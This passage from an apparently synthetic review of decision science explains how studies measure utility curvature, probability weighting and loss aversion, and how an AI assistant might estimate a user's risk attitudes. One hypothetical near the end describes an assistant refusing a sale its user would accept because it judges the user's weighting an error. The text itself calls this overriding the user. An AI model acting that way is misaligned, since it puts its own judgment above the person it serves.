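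Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents. The participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose between two operations before anyone could tell which disease it was. For one disease, the common operation gave five years of life and the new one gave two. For the other, the common operation gave six years, and participants stated how many years the new one would have to give to make the two operations equally attractive. Their answer then replaced the six years in the next question. The 41 usable sets of answers averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so the steps grew from 5.3 years to 8.4, as expected if each further year adds less utility.

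The same people then answered conventional questions. If they had followed expected utility, their certainty equivalents for a series of even-chance gambles would have matched the first three of those averages. They were lower, at 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years. Twenty participants also gave probability equivalents, which under expected utility would have been 25%, 50% and 75%. The averages were 54%, 70% and 88%. An analyst relying on the probability equivalents would have inferred far more utility curvature than the tradeoff questions showed.

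In a second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students chose between investments whose returns depended on an election. To compare money with life-years, Wakker and Deneffe rescaled each person's chain to run from 0 to 1. The outcome with utility halfway between those of the endpoints was at 0.475 for money and 0.458 for life-years, which was not a statistically significant difference. The corresponding certainty equivalents were 0.462 and 0.392, a significant difference. People were more cautious with years of life than with money. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the extra caution to departures from expected utility, because utility curvature seemed to be about the same for both.

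That conclusion is plausible, but the samples are too small to show that the two curvatures are equal. The tradeoff questions always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the gap between methods. Sixteen of the 81 participants also added the same amount at every step, which is an easy way to finish the task and makes utility look linear even if it isn't.

### From utilities to weights

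A finished chain can also serve to measure the weighting function. With n equal steps, the experimenter can set the utility of x₀ to 0 and that of xₙ to 1, so that xᵢ has a utility of i/n. The participant then names the chance pᵢ of winning xₙ, and otherwise x₀, that is as good as having xᵢ for certain. Under rank-dependent utility this gives:

w(pᵢ) = i/n

The person in the table would accept about a 65% chance of $384, and otherwise $100, in place of a certain $237. Because $237 is halfway between $100 and $384 in utility, a 65% chance must have a weight of one half. Abdellaoui used this two-stage procedure in 2000 to measure each participant's utility and weighting functions without assuming a formula for either. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) reports that he found a weight of one half for a 65% chance of a gain and a 53% chance of a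 loss. His participants therefore underweighted moderate chances of a gain more than moderate chances of a loss.

Han Bleichrodt and Jose Luis Pinto applied the same idea to life-years in 2000. They first built a chain of equally spaced outcomes, then kept the probability fixed and had participants adjust an outcome. They estimated the utility of that outcome by interpolating between points on the chain. This method avoids asking people to answer in probabilities, which Wakker and Deneffe suspected makes them pay too much attention to the risk. Bleichrodt and Pinto again found the inverted S, so the pattern is not limited to money.

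### Linking losses to gains

The tradeoff method can produce one chain for gains and another for losses, but the two are on separate scales, and measuring loss aversion requires comparing them. In 2007, Abdellaoui and colleagues connected the scales without assuming a formula for utility or probability weighting.

They first built a chain of two steps on each side and used it to find the probability with a weight of one half. The median was 60% for gains and 59% for losses. Once the experimenter knows this probability for a participant, a single certainty equivalent locates the point halfway in utility between any two losses or any two gains. To join the scales, they took a loss L that they had already measured and asked for three more amounts:

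1. A larger loss ℓ, such that an even chance of ℓ or nothing is as bad as losing L for certain. This means w⁻(0.5)·v(ℓ) = v(L).
2. A gain g, such that an even chance of g or ℓ is as good as nothing. This means w⁺(0.5)·v(g) = −w⁻(0.5)·v(ℓ).
3. A smaller gain G, such that G for certain is as good as an even chance of g or nothing. This means v(G) = w⁺(0.5)·v(g).

Combining the three gives v(G) = −v(L). The unknown weights on an even chance cancel, and the experimenter has found a gain G that feels exactly as good as the loss L feels bad.

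The participants were 48 economics students in France with a typical monthly income of 8,000 francs. They considered hypothetical losses of up to 100,000 francs. The median answers fitted power utility functions with exponents of 0.75 for gains and 0.74 for losses. Utility for losses was convex for 33 students, meaning that each further franc lost hurt less than the one before, and concave for only 4, meaning that each further franc lost hurt more.

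Gains had to be about 1.9 times as large as losses to balance them. However, researchers have defined loss aversion in several ways, and the same answers looked very different under each:

| What counts as loss aversion | Loss-averse students, of 48 | Median coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A loss has more disutility than an equal gain has utility | 39 | 1.69 |
| Utility is steeper just below the reference point than just above it | 35 | 2.54 |
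| Utility is steeper at each loss than at the equal gain | 30 | 1.48 |
| Utility per franc is greater for every loss than for any gain | 15 | 0.74 |
| Utility is steeper at every loss than at any gain | 13 | 0.43 |

A λ taken from one paper could therefore be badly wrong in a model that defines λ differently, even if the original measurement was perfect.

One of the consistency checks also failed. For each of four pairs of gains and losses that should have balanced, students stated the chance of winning that would make the gamble as attractive as getting nothing. Prospect theory predicts the same chance for every pair, but the median was 64% for the largest amounts and 52% for the smallest. Accumulated errors in the chain or a real failure of the theory could have caused this.

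### Measuring a single weight

The 2007 procedure takes 18 to 20 measurements. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2008), in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, reduced this to between 10 and 12, or about 15 minutes, by accepting a power function for utility. They keep the probability the same in every question about gains, so that only one point on the weighting function matters, and they treat its weight δ as one more unknown. For a lottery that pays x or a smaller amount y, the certainty equivalent is:

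G = [δ·(x^α − y^α) + y^α]^(1/α)

When y is zero, the formula reduces to G = x·δ^(1/α), and the analyst cannot tell curvature from weighting, for the reason given in the previous section. Four of the six gain lotteries in the experiment were of this kind. The other two make it possible to separate curvature from weighting, because one paid €10,000 or €6,000 and the other paid €10,000 or €8,000. With the median estimates, a power of 0.86 and a weight of 0.46, the formula prices an even chance of €10,000 or €6,000 at about €7,800. Doubling the power and squaring the weight would leave the prices of the first four lotteries unchanged but reduce this one to about €6,980. The students' median answer was €7,810, close to the price from the median estimates.

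Abdellaoui and colleagues tested 48 graduate students in economics and mathematics and kept the data from 47. They offered one student, drawn at random, a real payment of a tenth of the winnings from one gain question. As a test, every student answered the gain questions once with a chance of one half and once with a chance of two thirds. When the model included the probability weight, the estimates of curvature did not differ significantly between the two chances. Under expected utility, which omits the weight, the median power was 0.80 at one half and 0.53 at two thirds, so real people's answers lead to the same error as the earlier worked example.

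The results for losses show that people can be risk-seeking even when their utility is concave. The median power for losses was 1.06, which makes utility slightly concave and would by itself make people risk-averse. But the median weight on an even chance of a loss was only 0.45. Together these figures make an even chance of losing €10,000 as bad as a certain loss of about €4,700. This is less than the average loss of €5,000, so the typical student was risk-seeking for such a loss. Of the 47 students, 28 had concave utility for losses, but only 16 were risk-averse for losses overall. Risk seeking was the most common attitude, though not a majority, with 20 students, and the other 11 were mixed.

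The two experiments found different typical shapes of utility for losses, although both allowed for probability weighting and both used French students. Abdellaoui and colleagues concluded in 2008 that treating utility for losses as linear does little harm when describing a group. It could do a great deal of harm when describing an individual, since their estimates of the power for losses ranged from 0.64 to 5.33, the highest with a standard error of 3.81.

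Their median λ was 2.61, but λ depends on the unit of money when the powers for gains and losses differ. The published figures correspond to a unit of €10,000. The same median utility function has a λ of about 1.65 in units of €1,000 and about 0.41 in single euros. The last value seems to indicate the opposite of loss aversion, but the predicted choices are identical in all three cases. A system that uses a published λ therefore also has to use the powers and unit that go with it.

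Richard Gonzalez and George Wu had already shown in 1999 how much detail about an individual one can recover with more patience. They collected certainty equivalents for 165 two-outcome lotteries from each of ten people, and estimated a separate utility for every amount and a separate weight for every probability. To summarise the resulting curves they used a formula with two parameters:

w(p) = δ·p^γ / (δ·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

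γ sets how strongly the weights respond to differences in probability, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. Fitting the median answers gave a γ of 0.44, a δ of 0.77 and a utility power of 0.49. People differed in both γ and δ, so someone could be poor at telling probabilities apart without being especially drawn to gambling. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that the Tversky-Kahneman formula did not fit these participants.

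### What the methods cost

Every answer in a tradeoff chain becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and of equal size, the error in the ninth amount will be about three times that in the first, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. In practice this may matter little. Bleichrodt and Pinto found the effect negligible in their own data, and a later study of similar chains found the same. The 2008 method avoids this accumulation because none of its certainty equivalents depends on an earlier one.

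Chains also give participants a reason to misreport. Suppose the person in the table says $250 when their true x₁ is $167. The next question will then contain a lottery that pays $250 where it would have paid $167. If the experimenter plays out one randomly chosen question for real money, exaggerating early makes the later questions more valuable. Wakker and Deneffe, and Abdellaoui and colleagues in 2007, avoided this problem by not tying payment to the answers, which leaves some doubt about whether people would behave the same way with real money. According to the 2007 paper's review of earlier work, real payments do not systematically change the general pattern in such tasks, but tend to make answers less variable and less risk-seeking.

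The questions are demanding too. Wakker and Deneffe discarded nine of their 54 participants in the life-years experiment because they could not answer, skipped questions or preferred less to more, and another four because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Later experimenters made the task easier by offering a series of simple choices that closed in on each answer, but at five choices per answer, a dozen certainty equivalents take 60 choices. Students were also inconsistent when Abdellaoui and colleagues repeated a choice close to the point of indifference in 2008, choosing the same option only 66% of the time.

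All these methods assume that the experimenter knows the reference point, which they nearly always take to be zero. If the person in the table had been counting on $200, the lottery with x₁ = $167 would contain only losses, while the one with x₂ = $237 would mix a gain with a loss. Prospect theory calculates the weight on the same 50% event differently in the two lotteries, so the weights would no longer cancel and the steps would no longer be equal in utility. The experimenter might not be able to tell this from the answers.

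### What an AI system could borrow

The tradeoff method requires pairs of choices that differ in a specific way, and a system that only observes behavior will rarely see them. If the system can ask questions, it can create such pairs using events that its user already thinks about. A financial assistant might ask what return an investment would need if interest rates fall, to make up for a lower return if they rise. Neither the assistant nor the user would need to know how likely a fall is. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, extends the tradeoff method so that it can also measure loss aversion when the probabilities are unknown.

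The number of questions the system has to ask depends on the options it will face. If they all involve an even chance, it needs only the weight of that probability, which the 2008 method would provide. If the probabilities vary, it needs more of the weighting curve. Long chains of linked questions would be a poor choice for an impatient user. A few unlinked questions with two non-zero prizes, combined with the statistical estimation described in the next section, would depend less on any single answer.

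The laboratory methods can also help catch mistakes. After building a chain with reference amounts of $10 and $50, an AI system could choose a new lower amount, find the upper amount that balances the first step, and check whether the same pair balances the later steps. Wakker and Deneffe advise analysts to show clients such inconsistencies and let the clients resolve them. The system could do the same with its users. They would have less reason to exaggerate than participants playing for prizes, because the system will act on what they say.

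A system would still have to ask about large enough amounts. Abdellaoui and colleagues used thousands of euros because utility is nearly linear over small sums, so questions about $20 reveal almost nothing about its curvature. A system that manages someone's retirement savings would need to ask about gains and losses on that scale, and the questions would have to be hypothetical.

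## Joint statistical estimation of utility and weighting

The tradeoff method needs questions designed in advance, and an error in one answer carries over into the next. Statistical estimation can use almost any varied set of risky choices and allows for errors in them. But the researcher has to assume formulas for utility, probability weighting and error, and all three affect the estimates.

### From choices to parameters

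The usual procedure is maximum likelihood. The researcher first picks the formulas, for example a power function for utility and the Tversky-Kahneman function for weighting. For any trial values of the parameters, a program computes the value of both options in each choice and converts the difference into a probability of choosing one over the other. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the choices the person actually made, and the program adjusts all the parameters at once to maximize it. Because the product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny, programs add their logarithms instead. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means a better fit.

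Suppose someone prefers a 10% chance of $100 to a certain $12, but prefers a certain $70 to a 90% chance of $100. With the 1992 parameters and a β of 1, the logistic rule gives these two choices probabilities of 86% and 75%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.15 and −0.29, and their sum is −0.44. With the same power but no probability weighting, the sum is about −12.9 because the two choices are much less likely.

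Under expected utility, no single power explains both choices, because the first requires a power above 1.09 and the second a power below 0.30. A program restricted to expected utility would therefore fit best with β set to zero. This models the person as choosing at random, with each option equally likely, and gives a total log-likelihood of −1.39.

Two choices are far too few to estimate three parameters, and here the fit would keep improving as β rose above 1. With a hundred or more varied choices, the likelihood usually has a peak. A sharp peak means the parameters have small standard errors, while a long ridge means very different parameter combinations fit almost equally well.

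The choice of formulas affects the estimates even when the data stay the same. Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn (2020), in *All at Once!*, re-estimated prospect theory from Tversky and Kahneman's own data, but gave each probability a separate weight instead of assuming that the weights follow a particular curve. They confirmed loss aversion, but found less distortion of probabilities than the original estimates imply, and rejected the convex utility for losses that Tversky and Kahneman had reported.

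### What counts as a mistake

Under the logistic rule, people make fewer mistakes as the difference in value grows. Suppose a person picks the better of two lotteries 60% of the time, and the experimenter then multiplies every amount by 25. With a power of 0.88, the difference in value becomes 17 times as large, and the rule predicts the better choice 99.9% of the time. But real people may keep making mistakes at the higher stakes. The program can fit these mistakes by lowering the power, which makes values grow more slowly, but it would then overestimate the curvature of the person's utility.

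One remedy, contextual utility, divides the difference in value by the gap in utility between the best and worst prizes in that pair of lotteries. Multiplying all the amounts by 25 then has no effect on the predicted choices. Another common addition is a "tremble", a small chance that the person picks an option at random, whatever the values are. Each assumption changes what the program infers from the same choices.

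A more serious problem arises if the person's preferences themselves vary from one question to the next. *Random expected utility and certainty equivalents* (Wilcox, 2017) showed that someone who always follows expected utility, but whose utility function varies at random, can give average certainty equivalents exactly like those an inverse-S weighting function predicts.

Suppose, for example, that the power in a person's utility function is 0.5 on half of all occasions and 2 on the other half, and that they never distort probabilities. They price a 10% chance of $100 at $1.00 when the power is 0.5 and $31.60 when it is 2, averaging $16.30. They price a 90% chance at $81.00 or $94.90, averaging $87.90. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that this person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The average price crosses the expected value at a probability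 of 0.38, almost exactly where Prelec's curve crosses the diagonal.

More answers of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because they would only make the averages more precise. Looking at the whole distribution of answers would help. If the power varied smoothly around a median of 1, the median price of every one-prize lottery would equal its expected value, and the apparent weighting would disappear. But a system that asks each question once has no distribution to look at. Wilcox concludes that the meaning of a certainty equivalent depends on what one assumes about why it varies.

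### A test with gains, losses and real money

Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, used maximum likelihood to test whether prospect theory describes people better than simpler theories do. They recruited 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students at Georgia State University. Each participant made 100 choices between two lotteries, knowing that one choice, picked at random, would determine their payment. In 68 choices every prize was a gain or zero, in 16 the prizes were losses, and 16 mixed gains with losses. Participants received money to cover any losses, for example $35 at the start of a choice in which they could lose up to $35. The expected payment for undergraduates was about $39. For the MBA students, Harrison and Swarthout multiplied most amounts by 20 or 25, which raised the expected payment to about $210 and the largest prize to $750. They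 paid out $42,258 in all.

The design tests whether people react to a loss as a loss or work out how much money they will end up with. Suppose a participant receives $35 and must choose between losing $17 for certain and an even chance of losing $35. Someone with the 1992 parameters who treats the $35 as already theirs finds the even chance as bad as a certain loss of about $14, so they gamble. If the same person instead sees the offer as a choice between gaining $18 for certain and an even chance of gaining $35, the gamble is worth about $13 to them, so they take the $18. Rank-dependent utility, which has no reference point, predicts the same choice under both descriptions.

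Harrison and Swarthout fitted five models to each participant's choices: expected utility, rank-dependent utility, prospect theory, dual theory (rank-dependent utility with linear utility), and a theory in which people dislike disappointing outcomes. Most participants behaved as if they combined the losses with the money they had received. Rank-dependent utility best described around 60% of participants, and expected utility came second. Almost nobody was best described by any of the other three models.

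This is strong evidence that participants need not treat a loss shown on a screen as a loss. It is weaker evidence against prospect theory as a whole, partly because Harrison and Swarthout classified participants under expected utility, the simpler model, unless prospect theory fitted significantly better. One participant's choices fitted prospect theory better, but with a p-value of 0.19, so that person was counted under expected utility. A hundred noisy choices will often be too few to justify a model with so many parameters, even if it is true. Harrison and Swarthout also treated error differently across the models. They used contextual utility for expected utility and rank-dependent utility, but not for prospect theory, where they argued that it is theoretically inappropriate.

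The results are less clear when the undergraduates' choices are pooled and treated as one person's. Rank-dependent utility had the best log-likelihood, at −10,456, compared with −10,818 for expected utility and −10,936 for prospect theory. But prospect theory predicted the most choices correctly, 76% compared with 73% and 71% for the other two, and two formal tests that compare the models choice by choice favoured it. The differences in log-likelihood are also small in practice. Over the 17,700 choices, rank-dependent utility gave the chosen option a typical probability of about 55%, and the other two models about 54%.

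The models' utility estimates differed much more than their quality of fit. From the same pooled choices, the estimated power for gains was 0.55 under expected utility, 0.30 under rank-dependent utility and 0.79 under prospect theory. The rank-dependent estimate combines strongly curved utility with a weighting function that overweights good outcomes, and their effects on risk-taking largely cancel. A system that copied only the utility function would give very different advice depending on which model it copied from.

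One reply from defenders of prospect theory is that participants don't feel the loss of money that an experimenter has just handed them. Harrison and Swarthout anticipated this and had another 58 undergraduates first earn their money in a quiz on current events, history and geography. The pooled estimate of λ rose from 1.34 to 1.76 and prospect theory described more participants than before, though rank-dependent utility still described the most. A defender could object that the quiz was too easy to make the money feel earned, since everyone won the full $80. Harrison and Swarthout respond that advocates of the theory should then propose a procedure that would make it feel earned.

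A defender could also point out that prospect theory does not specify the reference point. Participants who did not yet count the $35 as theirs would treat every outcome as a gain, and prospect theory would then make the same predictions as rank-dependent utility. This saves the theory but makes the learner's task harder, because the learner can no longer assume that the starting amount in a question is the user's reference point.

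### Estimating many people at once

Most estimates for individuals are based on few choices and have large errors. Tversky and Kahneman dealt with this by fitting each of their 25 students separately and reporting the median of each parameter. As Harrison and Swarthout point out, the student with the median λ may have had quite different values of the other parameters, so the "median student" described in this and many other accounts may not resemble any of the 25.

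Hierarchical estimation uses the whole group to improve the estimate for each member. It assumes that each person's parameters come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution together with the individuals. In the Bayesian version, the program starts from a vague prior for the group and updates it with everybody's choices. An individual whose choices say little about a parameter then ends up close to the group average, while one who has answered clearly and often keeps a distinctive estimate. If everything follows a normal distribution, the combined estimate is

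(m/s² + g/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the group average, s is the spread between people, g is the estimate from the person's own answers and e is its standard error. Suppose the group average for γ is 0.68 with a spread of 0.15, and a new user's answers alone suggest 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20. The combined estimate is 0.58, so most of the user's apparent peculiarity counts as noise.

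Before relying on any such method, a researcher can run a recovery test, which means simulating choices from known parameters and checking whether the method recovers those parameters. In 2011 Håkan Nilsson, Jörg Rieskamp and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers ran this test on their hierarchical version of prospect theory, using the 1992 parameters. The method underestimated λ and estimated a much lower power for gains than for losses, although the two were equal in the simulation.

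This happens because unequal powers for gains and losses can have nearly the same effect as loss aversion. At $100, a λ of 2.25 with a power of 0.88 on both sides makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A λ of 1.56 does the same if the power is 0.80 for gains and still 0.88 for losses. The two versions differ at other amounts, but too little to be told apart reliably from noisy choices. Nilsson and his colleagues therefore also fitted a version with equal powers. In data from 30 real people who had each made 180 choices, this gave typical values of 0.91 for the power and 1.02 for λ, which means almost no loss aversion.

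A designer can run a recovery test before collecting any user's answers, to check whether the set of questions is too small or too uniform. The test cannot show that real people follow the assumed model, because the simulated answers are generated from that model.

### Where people differ

When researchers fit every parameter separately for every person, some of the differences they find are noise. In *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes*, Richard (2022) examined which parameters need to vary between people. Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalia Spinu had collected the data from 139 people at the Technical University of Moldova, each of whom made 70 choices between lotteries. One in three participants played a choice for real, and the average winnings exceeded half a week's salary.

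Richard fitted rank-dependent utility hierarchically to four fifths of the choices and predicted the rest. The weighting function was Prelec's two-parameter version, which separates sensitivity to probability from elevation, the height of the whole curve. Richard then forced everyone to share some of the parameters. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction:

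| What varies between people | Choices predicted correctly | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and weighting | 71% | 0.36 |
| Weighting only | 71% | 0.36 |
| Elevation only | 70% | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity only | 67% | 0.22 |
| Utility only | 66% | 0.22 |
| Utility only, with no probability weighting | 63% | 0.19 |

Giving everyone the same utility function made the predictions no worse, but giving everyone the same weighting function made them a good deal worse. Richard concludes that these people's risk attitudes differ only in their weighting, and mostly in its elevation. When participants saw five of the choices a second time, they gave the same answer only about 70% of the time, so no model could have predicted much better than the best ones here.

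With one-prize lotteries, a change in the elevation of the weighting function can exactly offset a change in the power of the utility function. The two parameters do not appear to be interchangeable in these data, because individual utility functions did not make up for the shared weighting function. The result also held without fixed formulas for either function and under different assumptions about the noise.

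The result is less certain to hold elsewhere. Most of the participants were students at one university, and the largest prize was about a week's salary. People who value such sums similarly may still disagree about the value of a second million or a tenth year of life. Because every prize was a gain, the data also provide no evidence about differences in loss aversion.

If the finding holds more widely, the choice between the narrow and wide readings of a true risk attitude matters much more. On the narrow reading, which keeps only the utility function, all 139 participants would receive the same advice on every lottery. Richard considers this conclusion but does not draw it, because not everyone regards probability weighting as irrational, and because the utility function that best predicts choices may not measure well-being.

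### The average of 812 estimates

The meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues combines results from about 52,000 participants in 69 countries. It also uses a hierarchical model, with estimates from published studies in place of individual people. The model pulls imprecise estimates towards the overall average and barely changes precise ones. Curvature here is one minus the power, so a curvature of 0.33 corresponds to a power of 0.67. Sensitivity and elevation are the γ and δ of Gonzalez and Wu's formula, and both equal 1 when there is no distortion.

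| Parameter | Average | 95% interval for the average | Variation between studies explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility curvature for gains | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.36 | 49.5% |
| Likelihood sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 21.5% |
| Elevation | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.02 | 20.9% |

The average curve is an inverse S that is neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. The intervals are narrow because there are many estimates, but they describe only the average. The last column shows how much of the variation between studies Imai and colleagues could explain using all the study characteristics they recorded, including country, participants, formulas and payments. Nearly four fifths of the variation in the two weighting parameters remained unexplained. They could predict with 99.2% probability that a new study would find a sensitivity below 1, but not how far below, or whether its participants would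 be optimists or pessimists.

The best single predictor was how researchers had asked the questions. Studies that set a lottery beside a list of sure amounts reported curvature that was 0.25 lower and sensitivity that was 0.17 lower than studies that presented one pair of options at a time. Studies with hypothetical payments also reported lower sensitivity, by 0.11. Other differences between the studies could explain some of this, but a 2024 experiment by Ranoua Bouchouicha and colleagues presented identical choices in both formats, and its results support a causal effect of the format.

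Differences this large can reverse a person's apparent attitude to risk. Someone with the three average values would pay $7.75 for a 10% chance of $100, which is less than its expected value, and $73.50 for a 90% chance. If we shift the curvature and sensitivity by the amounts associated with lists, the price of the 90% chance barely changes, to $73.20, but the price of the 10% chance rises to $21.40. A learner could conclude that its user avoids long shots or seeks them, depending on the layout of its questions.

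The first of these prices also shows the danger of combining averages. Risk seeking for unlikely gains is among the best-known findings in the field, but a hypothetical person with all three average values would not show it, because the average curvature outweighs the average overweighting of small probabilities.

### Loss aversion across studies

Imai and colleagues left out loss aversion because *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) had already covered it. That paper combined 607 estimates from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017, and put the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Unlike the other parameters, λ varied little with the recorded features of a study. The working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reported that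 about 94% of the raw estimates were above 1. Their median was only 1.69, lower than the mean because a minority of very high estimates pulled the mean up.

A smaller meta-analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues found a much lower average λ of 1.31, close to Harrison and Swarthout's 1.34. It fitted the same version of prospect theory to the original choices from 17 articles, where these were available. With a λ of 1.31, someone with a power of 0.88 and equal weights for gains and losses would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain were at least $136. With the larger meta-analysis's average of 1.955, the gain would have to be at least $214.

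The broad meta-analysis covers more kinds of people and decisions, but it mixes several definitions of λ, and the French experiment in the previous section showed that different definitions can give very different numbers for the same answers. The narrow meta-analysis applies a single definition to a small and possibly unusual set of studies. Together, they support the claim that losses usually count for more than gains, but how much more is typical remains uncertain. For an individual, answers to a few questions about mixed gambles would be more informative than either average.

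### The same person a month later

A system that learns someone's risk attitude will probably still be using it months later. Stefan Zeisberger, Dennis Vrecko and Thomas Langer estimated the prospect-theory parameters of a group of students twice, a month apart. The group's average parameters were very stable, but the parameters of about a third of the students changed significantly.

Part of any such change may not be real. If the likelihood has a long ridge, small differences in the answers can move the best estimate far along it, from a low power with high elevation to a higher power with low elevation, while the model's predicted choices barely change. A system should therefore compare what the old and new estimates imply for the decisions it faces, such as the price of a typical lottery, instead of comparing the parameters. It should also allow for inconsistent answers. If people change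 about 30% of their answers to repeated questions within a single half-hour session, as they did in Moldova, a few different answers a month later are not evidence that their attitudes have changed.

Real changes in risk attitudes also matter. A user who has lost a job or had a child may reasonably want less risk than before. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how such events affect risk attitudes, so a system would have to ask the user again afterwards.

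### Probabilities learned from experience

All the estimates in both tables come from choices in which the experimenter stated the odds. When people instead learn the odds by trying the options, for example by repeatedly pressing two buttons, many researchers have found the opposite pattern, an S-shaped curve that underweights rare events. Imai and colleagues excluded these studies from their averages because another group had already reviewed them.

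One reason for the difference is that a small sample often contains no rare events. Someone who tries an option ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. They may then ignore that outcome, and a learner that knows the true odds will interpret this as extreme underweighting. Missing rare events cannot be the whole explanation, since Barron and Yechiam found that people underweighted rare events even while overestimating their probability.

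Experience also seems to change how people treat odds they already know. Imai and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider, who stated the probabilities in full and also let participants draw samples from the options. The samples added no information, but they eliminated the usual insensitivity to probability. The result fits theories, examined in the next section, that attribute the inverse S to difficulty processing stated probabilities.

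A learner can misjudge a person's preferences if it applies a probability weighting curve estimated from one kind of choice to a different kind. For example, a driver who has crossed the same bridge every day for years has learned the odds of a long delay from experience, and she ignores the small chance of one. If an assistant interprets her choices with a curve from laboratory lotteries, it will assume that she overweights that chance. To explain why she still takes the bridge, it will have to conclude that she hardly minds being late.

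### A starting assumption for a new user

Before a new user has answered any questions, published average parameter estimates are a better starting assumption than expected utility with no distortion. Based on these averages, a system can expect a user who reads stated odds to respond too weakly to differences between them, and usually to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The system can also start its search for the user's own parameters from the averages, which helps when it has only a few answers and the likelihood has no clear peak.

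The averages do not show how far the system should trust them over the user's own answers. In the earlier example, a user's answers suggested a γ of 0.40, and the combined estimate was 0.58 when the spread between people was about 0.15. With a spread of 0.40, it would be 0.46. Imai and colleagues caution that their meta-analysis measures variation between studies, most of which average over many participants, and that there is no good benchmark for comparing it with variation between people. To estimate the spread between people, a designer needs data on individuals, preferably from the system's own users.

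The spread matters less as answers accumulate. With sixteen times as many answers of the same quality, the standard error would fall from 0.20 to 0.05, and the two estimates would be 0.43 and 0.40. But if the first estimate took a dozen questions, this precision would take nearly two hundred. Few users would answer that many, so the starting assumption will keep influencing the advice most of them get.

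The starting values also have to match how the system asks its questions. Averages from lists of sure amounts suit an assistant that shows users such lists, but may mislead one that offers two options at a time. About 80% of the estimates that Imai and colleagues collected came from university students, mostly in laboratories and for modest sums, so a pension adviser should treat these estimates as only a rough guide to people near retirement.

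## Experiments on whether the distortions are preferences or errors

A learner that has estimated someone's utility and probability weighting still has to decide whether to act on the weighting or remove it. Suppose the person from the worked example holds a ticket with a 90% chance of $100, and a dealer offers $75 for it. The person values the ticket at $67.90, so an assistant that respects the weighting would sell. Without the weighting, the curvature of their utility would make the ticket worth $88.70, so an assistant that treats the weighting as an error would refuse an offer the user would have taken. Refusing saves the user about $14 if the weighting is an error, but overrides them for no good reason if it is part of how they want to deal with risk.

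Choices between lotteries cannot show whether the distortions are preferences or errors, so researchers have studied tasks that resemble lotteries but carry no risk, how sure people are of their answers, and what people do when given a chance to change them.

### Lotteries with the risk taken out

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, for example 90 boxes with $25 and 10 with nothing. In the lottery, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays its contents. In the lottery's "deterministic mirror", the experimenter opens all 100 boxes and pays the average, so the same boxes pay $22.50 for certain. Attitudes to risk can't affect the mirror's value, and anyone who chooses $20 instead gives up $2.50.

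The main sample was 184 people recruited online. Each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 corresponding mirrors, and the order of the two sets was random. For most tasks they compared the boxes with a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps. Each person received $6 and had a 20% chance of also being paid according to one of their choices.

On average, participants valued the mirrors in the same fourfold pattern as the lotteries, for example overvaluing unlikely gains and undervaluing likely ones. The distortion was about 97% as large as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as large. A mirror with a $10 loss in half of the boxes and a $16 gain in the other half pays $3 for certain, so there is no risk of a loss. Yet on average, participants still required a gain well above $10 to choose such a mirror over nothing.

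The same people tended to show the distortions in both settings, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, the pattern one would expect if the distortions were purely a taste for risk. Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the reason, since the results hardly changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100. He suggests that people make a rough guess to avoid the effort of working out how to approach the problem.

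With 113 university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong. Some of this gap could reflect a real dislike of losses, but it could also arise because risk makes a problem harder to think about. In an earlier experiment, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa found that removing the risk from a bidding task cut the rate of overbidding by 20 percentage points, even though overbidding was a mistake in both versions.

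### Did participants understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025. Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, although each question had only three answers to choose from. Among the 25% who answered every question correctly, the median person valued mirrors at the amount they paid out and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Many participants also gave answers that make no sense on any theory. About 21% valued a smaller chance of a prize above a larger chance of the same prize, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

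Some of these people probably took the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers on a price list can look like probability weighting. Suppose four fifths of participants value every mirror correctly and the rest pick a random amount between $0 and $25. The average valuation would be $4.50 for the $2.50 mirror and $20.50 for the $22.50 mirror. These averages would match the pattern of probability weighting even though nobody had weighted a probability, but the medians would still be correct.

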